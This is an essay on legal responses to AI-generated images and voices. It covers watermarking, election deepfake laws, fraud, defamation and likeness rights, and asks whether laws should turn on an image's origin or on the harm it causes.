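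Marks added by cameras would give better evidence of authenticity, but they would also harm people whose real pictures leak. A woman can now hint that a leaked nude is fake, or leave people unsure. If her phone signed the photograph and the signature survives, the posted copy carries proof that it is real. Phone makers could reduce this risk by letting people turn off signing for individual pictures, or by removing the signature when someone shares a picture privately.

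### What marks are still good for

Even where guilt does not depend on whether a picture is real or AI-generated, a mark can help the police find out who made it. A signed record or a watermark can identify the company whose generator produced the picture. The company may then be able to match it with an account, particularly if the mark includes a time and a unique reference, as California requires. James Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, and marks could have shown investigators which of them to approach. A regulator could use the same information to find out which general-purpose generators keep producing nudes of real people, which it needs to know to enforce the EU's ban.

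Tracing works less well under the European rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, marks should show how content was made and not who made it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. The police would have to rely on records that a company keeps for other reasons. The code also leaves logging optional, although logs would be the most useful layer once a picture has lost its marks. There is a good privacy reason for this, since a leaked log of every picture that users have generated would be dangerous. Ordinary users can't easily check whether a mark identifies a generator or a person. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate key, and that no outside test would reveal it.

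Investigators also need detectors that read more than one company's marks. Massin (2026) reports in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has been partnering with other developers, including Apple and OpenAI. Under the guidelines, a company may rely on its own detection tool for now if that tool works with other companies' tools, but common standards are expected to replace such tools later.

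Marks can also clear people of offences they did not commit. One of Strahler's victims received pictures she had never seen before, showing her changing her clothes. If that happened to a woman in England, the police might suspect her flatmate of hiding a camera. A watermark covering the whole scene would suggest that someone had used a generator and an ordinary photograph of her, which could spare the flatmate a charge of voyeurism. She would also learn from the mark that there was probably no camera in her home, which a conviction under a single offence covering both real and generated images need not establish. Police would have to check that nobody had run a real recording through an AI editor.

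A watermark or label matters more for offences that depend on whether the image is real or AI-generated. If a man charged with creating a fake claims that his colleague sent him the picture, a generator's watermark makes his story much harder to believe. Under India's rules, an uploader's answer about whether a picture is synthetic could become evidence of what he knew. Under the parallel American offences, a mark would help a prosecutor choose which one to charge.

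A reliable mark could also help police decide which images to examine first. When they seize thousands of sexual images of children, they need to find the ones that show a child who may still be in danger, and they could leave pictures that are probably generated until later. They should still examine every picture, because an offender can alter a photograph of real abuse with an AI tool, and the result may carry a genuine mark. A generated picture may also have a real child's face. If police routinely ignored marked pictures, people who trade in real ones would have a reason to get them marked.

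## Choosing where else origin should be ignored

As with intimate images, people can no longer judge the origin of some other material by looking or listening. Legislators have also written rules on AI-made election adverts, cloned voices and imitated performances, and each time they have had to decide whether the use of AI should matter. The best way to decide is to consider how the harm arises.

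Some material harms a person by what it depicts, whatever viewers believe about it. A realistic sexual picture of a real woman is the clearest case. A law against this kind of harm can ignore whether the material is AI-generated and whether it is labeled that way.

Other material does harm only when somebody believes it. In such cases, a court needs to know whether the message is false, but not which tool produced it. For example, a company that pays a fake invoice loses the same amount whether or not the forger used AI.

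Rules about records have to consider authenticity, because people want a record to show something that happened. A news photograph of a flooded town is useful because a camera was there, so a generated picture of the flood is useless as a record, even if every detail happens to be right.

The same item can do more than one kind of harm. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. The call used his voice without permission and misled voters about who was speaking and whether they could vote in both elections. If a newspaper had published the recording as Biden's own words, it would also have been a false record. A single rule on "AI voices" would not address any of these harms well.

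### Defamation and fraud

Defamation law already depends on what readers would believe rather than on how an image was made. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued a British Sunday newspaper that had printed pictures of their faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had produced the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The House of Lords rejected the claim because anyone who read the whole article would have known that the actors had not posed. Neither side's argument depended on the software used. This result suits a law about false beliefs, but it makes defamation a poor remedy for sexual fakes, because an image that readers know is fake may not be defamatory.

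Fraud law also applies regardless of the tool used. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call in which the other participants, including a senior finance executive, were deepfakes. Under England's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits an offence by dishonestly making a false representation to gain money or property, or to make someone else lose it. The maximum sentence is ten years. In a case like Arup's, a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive was not on the call, and could use his diary and phone records to do so, but would not have to prove which program imitated him.

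Courts are reading some other laws in the same way. Techdirt's *9th circuit* describes an August 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western United States that an AI agent does not itself "access" a computer under the federal hacking law. A person does, though it is hard to determine which person.

### AI voices in phone calls

Less than three weeks after the Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI voices, including cloned ones, count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act bars most calls to consumers that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Someone who receives an unlawful call can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

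The ruling treats a recording of a real person and an AI voice alike, whether or not the message is true. Origin matters only in that the rule does not cover live human callers, so an impressionist who rang voters one at a time pretending to be Biden would not break it. That makes sense in a law meant to prevent the nuisance of machines ringing thousands of people at once.

The distinction was easy to apply in 1991, when a recording could not answer questions. AI callers can now hold a conversation, so the person called may not know whether she spoke to a human, and may need the company's records to prove that she did not. The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so they could disagree with it, although "artificial" seems a natural word for synthesised speech.

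The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million under a different rule. That rule bars callers from disguising their number with intent to cause harm, whether the voice is real or AI-generated. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in 2025 of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

### Election deepfake laws

Several American states wrote new laws about synthetic election material instead. California's AB 2839, signed in September 2024, banned knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election material with malice. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the ban ran for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days after it. Material counted as deceptive if someone had digitally created or modified it so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record.

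Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, sued on the day the governor signed the bill. He had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Judge John Mendez ruled for him in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the Biden calls as an example. But he held that the law went much further than it needed to:

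- it covered material that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, whereas defamation and fraud require actual injury;
- it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one;
- anyone who received the material could sue, even if it had done nothing to them, and could sue people who merely reposted it.

A parody was lawful only with a disclaimer, which would have filled the screen on many of the videos and, the judge wrote, "would kill the joke".

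Without its words about digital creation, California's law would have covered more speech and failed for the same reasons. An election law that targets falsity instead of AI therefore also needs a specific injury and a specific victim to survive. The judge suggested some narrower versions, such as a ban on demonstrable lies about when, where or how to vote, or a right to sue only for candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech. A ban on lies about voting might well have covered the Biden calls, and it would have applied equally to a leaflet.

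A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to act on reports of election deepfakes. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mendez rejected it because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The 48-hour duty to remove intimate images doesn't have this problem, because Congress imposed it. California has appealed. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, lists briefs up to March 2026 but no decision.

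Section 609.771 of Minnesota's statutes, which is still in force, makes it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Its definition covers material whose production depended substantially on technical means, "rather than the ability of another individual to physically or verbally impersonate" the person, so the law can apply to a cloned voice but not to an impressionist's imitation.

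Suppose a campaign group posts a clip about a candidate a week before polling day. The clip has no label, the candidate did not consent, and the group knows that it is misleading. The table shows how the two election laws and ordinary defamation law would probably apply. It shows California's law as written, although the state can't enforce it.

| Clip | California, AB 2839 | Minnesota, s. 609.771 | Defamation |
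|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copy of his voice admits taking a bribe | Covered | Covered | Claim |
| An impressionist admits it in his voice | Arguable | Not covered | Claim |
| He reads out another politician's confession, and the caption calls it his own | Probably not covered | Not covered | Claim |
| An AI copy of his voice turns down a bribe | Not covered | Covered | No claim |

Any of the first three clips would give listeners the same false belief about him, but only defamation law treats the three alike. Defamation law is slow, though. A judgment two years later does nothing for a candidate who lost, and American courts rarely stop publication in advance. California's expert similarly argued that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. Mendez was unconvinced, because the state had not shown that fact-checking and crowd-written notes on posts would fail.

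No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) explains that Kohls failed to get an injunction in January 2025 because the judge thought the law did not cover videos he had labelled as parody. His fellow plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, failed because she had waited too long to sue over a law she had voted for. The Eighth Circuit upheld that decision in February 2026. In X's separate case, a judge ruled in December 2025 that the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. X amended its claim, which the state has asked the court to dismiss.

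In Kohls's Minnesota case, one of the state's expert witnesses on deepfakes filed a statement citing an article that ChatGPT had invented. The judge excluded the statement and said that the attorney general was personally responsible for checking what his office filed. A lawyer's duty not to mislead a court would have applied equally if a human assistant had invented the article.

Judges ruled against two more states in 2026. In January a judge rejected Hawaii's law. She thought the state had not shown that educating voters would work less well (The Washington Times, 2026). In September a judge found that Montana's law was probably unconstitutional. The law requires a disclaimer on adverts that contain AI-generated content, run within 60 days of an election, and are meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional,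 Judge Rules*, 2026). It does not require one on an attack advert voiced by an impressionist. The order protects only the former legislator and the political committee who sued (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026), so Montana can still enforce the law against everybody else.

Courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, so these defeats are weak evidence of how laws on intimate images would fare. An interviewee on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said that a law on AI-generated intimate images is probably much easier to defend than California's election law.

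### Rights over a face or a voice

Denmark has proposed adding two rights to its Copyright Act. The first would bar anyone from publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The second would protect performers against realistic imitations of their performances. According to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026), the first right would have an exception for material that is mainly satire, parody or social criticism, unless it is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. On 1 June 2026 the proposal was still a draft, with a planned start date of 1 July.

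The harm here is mostly in the depiction. A woman whose voice someone has imitated has a complaint even if nobody is fooled, so labels should make no difference. The Danish draft doesn't fully apply this principle, because it protects performers only where there is a likelihood of confusion with a real recording. According to Communia's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes*, the Commission pointed out in its February 2026 comments that a deepfake carrying the label required by the EU's AI Act might no longer confuse anyone and so might fall outside the new protection. Denmark could fix this by dropping the confusion test, though it would then have to rely more on its exceptions to protect parody.

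The Commission also objects to the use of copyright, which exists to encourage creative work, because people's faces exist without that incentive. The draft would protect performers for 50 years after their death, while EU law allows 50 years from the performance, and it could push platforms into filtering uploads for imitations. Communia, which campaigns for wider access to creative works and opposed the Danish plan from the start, would prefer a general right of personality. Such a right could also cover authentic pictures, which the Danish draft leaves to other laws.

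French law is closer to the test. Its general offence covers publishing algorithmically generated images or speech of a person without consent, but only if it is neither obvious nor stated that the material is artificial. The separate offence for sexual deepfakes has no such exception, so labelling them as artificial does not excuse them.

The NO FAKES bill would create a US federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. As introduced in April 2025, it covers highly realistic computer-generated replicas, with exceptions for news, criticism and parody, and a disclaimer is no defence. It also lets people ask platforms to remove replicas. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill of this kind, probably NO FAKES, in June 2026. A few senators had free speech concerns but thought they could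 settle them before a full vote. Like the DEFIANCE bill, NO FAKES will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

Existing American law depends less on technique. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford had hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to imitate her in an advert, and a federal appeals court held that Midler could sue. NO FAKES would not apply to a human sound-alike. Applied strictly, the test would count that as a gap, because the advert used Midler's identity just as a computer-generated replica would have. But limiting a law to computer-generated replicas can be a simple, if crude, way to protect speech, since impressionists, tribute acts and actors who play real people would need their own exceptions if it covered every imitation.

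### Rules about harm or rules about technique

One argument for writing AI rules around harm is that rules about technique miss some harmful cases. Minnesota's law doesn't cover two damaging lies in the table of election clips because no software faked the voice. Rules about technique also cover people who do nothing wrong. In Techdirt's *deepfakes*, Mike Masnick argued in August 2026 that the EU's marking rules target a threat that never really materialised, and that the burden falls mostly on people who use AI tools properly. He was writing mainly about watermarks in text. His claim about the threat is much weaker for pictures, given what Grok's users did in a few days.

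Technical definitions also become outdated. Like the American definition of a digital forgery, California's "digitally created or modified" may cover any photograph taken on a modern phone. A rule about technique also requires someone to prove how the image was made, as synthetic-only offences do.

The first argument against ignoring origin is the scale of AI forgery. Mei cites estimates of about 180,000 deepfake videos online in 2021 and 720,000 by the summer of 2022. Early tools needed thousands of images of a person, while later apps needed one. Lyons (2025) notes more generally in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* that AI lowers the barriers to creating content, which helps both artists and people who spread misinformation. Laws against harm depend on catching offenders one at a time. If police can bring 100 cases a year and there are 1,000 forgeries, a forger has a one in ten chance of prosecution.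 If software raises the number of forgeries to 100,000, the chance falls to one in a thousand, and the same penalty deters hardly anyone.

A rule that applies only after someone has been harmed also comes too late for the AI developer, the one company that could have refused to make the fake. When a customer asks for a copy of a politician's voice, the developer cannot tell whether he wants it for satire or for deceptive calls to voters on the eve of an election. If the law covers only the deception, the duty falls on the customer, and the developer can reasonably say it deceived nobody.

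These are good reasons to regulate tools, but not to write AI into the definition of every wrong. A legislature can make it an offence to lie by any means about the date of an election, and separately require voice-cloning companies to check that a speaker has consented. England has taken both approaches to intimate images. Its sharing offence applies however the image was made, and its supply offence covers only generators. A law can also set penalties that rise with volume, without mentioning AI. At $500 a call, a caller could owe $5 million for 10,000 unlawful automated calls, whether a machine or an actor voiced the message.

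### When nobody can check

A court applying a law about false beliefs may still have to decide whether a recording is real. Suppose someone posts a secret recording in which a candidate admits taking a bribe, and the candidate says it is fake. AI isn't an element of the wrong, but the recording is the only evidence of what he said, so the court can't decide whether the accusation is false without deciding whether the recording is real. A single offence of sharing real or fake intimate images avoids this problem.

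A regulator in that position can still ask who posted the recording and how they got it. A journalist can usually describe a source, a date and some attempt at confirmation, even if she has to protect the source's name, but someone posting from an anonymous account created a week earlier can't. If a publisher offers no such explanation, courts and regulators can treat that as evidence of recklessness without deciding whether the recording is real.

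Regulators can also control the channels that fraudsters use. American phone companies now have to sign calls digitally, so that the company receiving a call can check whether the caller has the right to use the number shown. The check works equally well whether the caller's voice is cloned or real. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Victims don't have to prove that the voice on the phone was synthetic, and the banks have a reason to delay suspicious payments.

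Neither method helps someone who needs a reliable record. A picture editor can phone the photographer, compare other pictures from the same street and check the weather, and an insurer can send someone to inspect the dented car. The draft rules on AI evidence would require similar checks in court if a party gave good reason to suspect a fake. When no such check is possible, it is safest to give the picture no weight as a record. That will sometimes mean ignoring a genuine picture, which will most hurt people who film abuses alone and have nobody to confirm what they saw.
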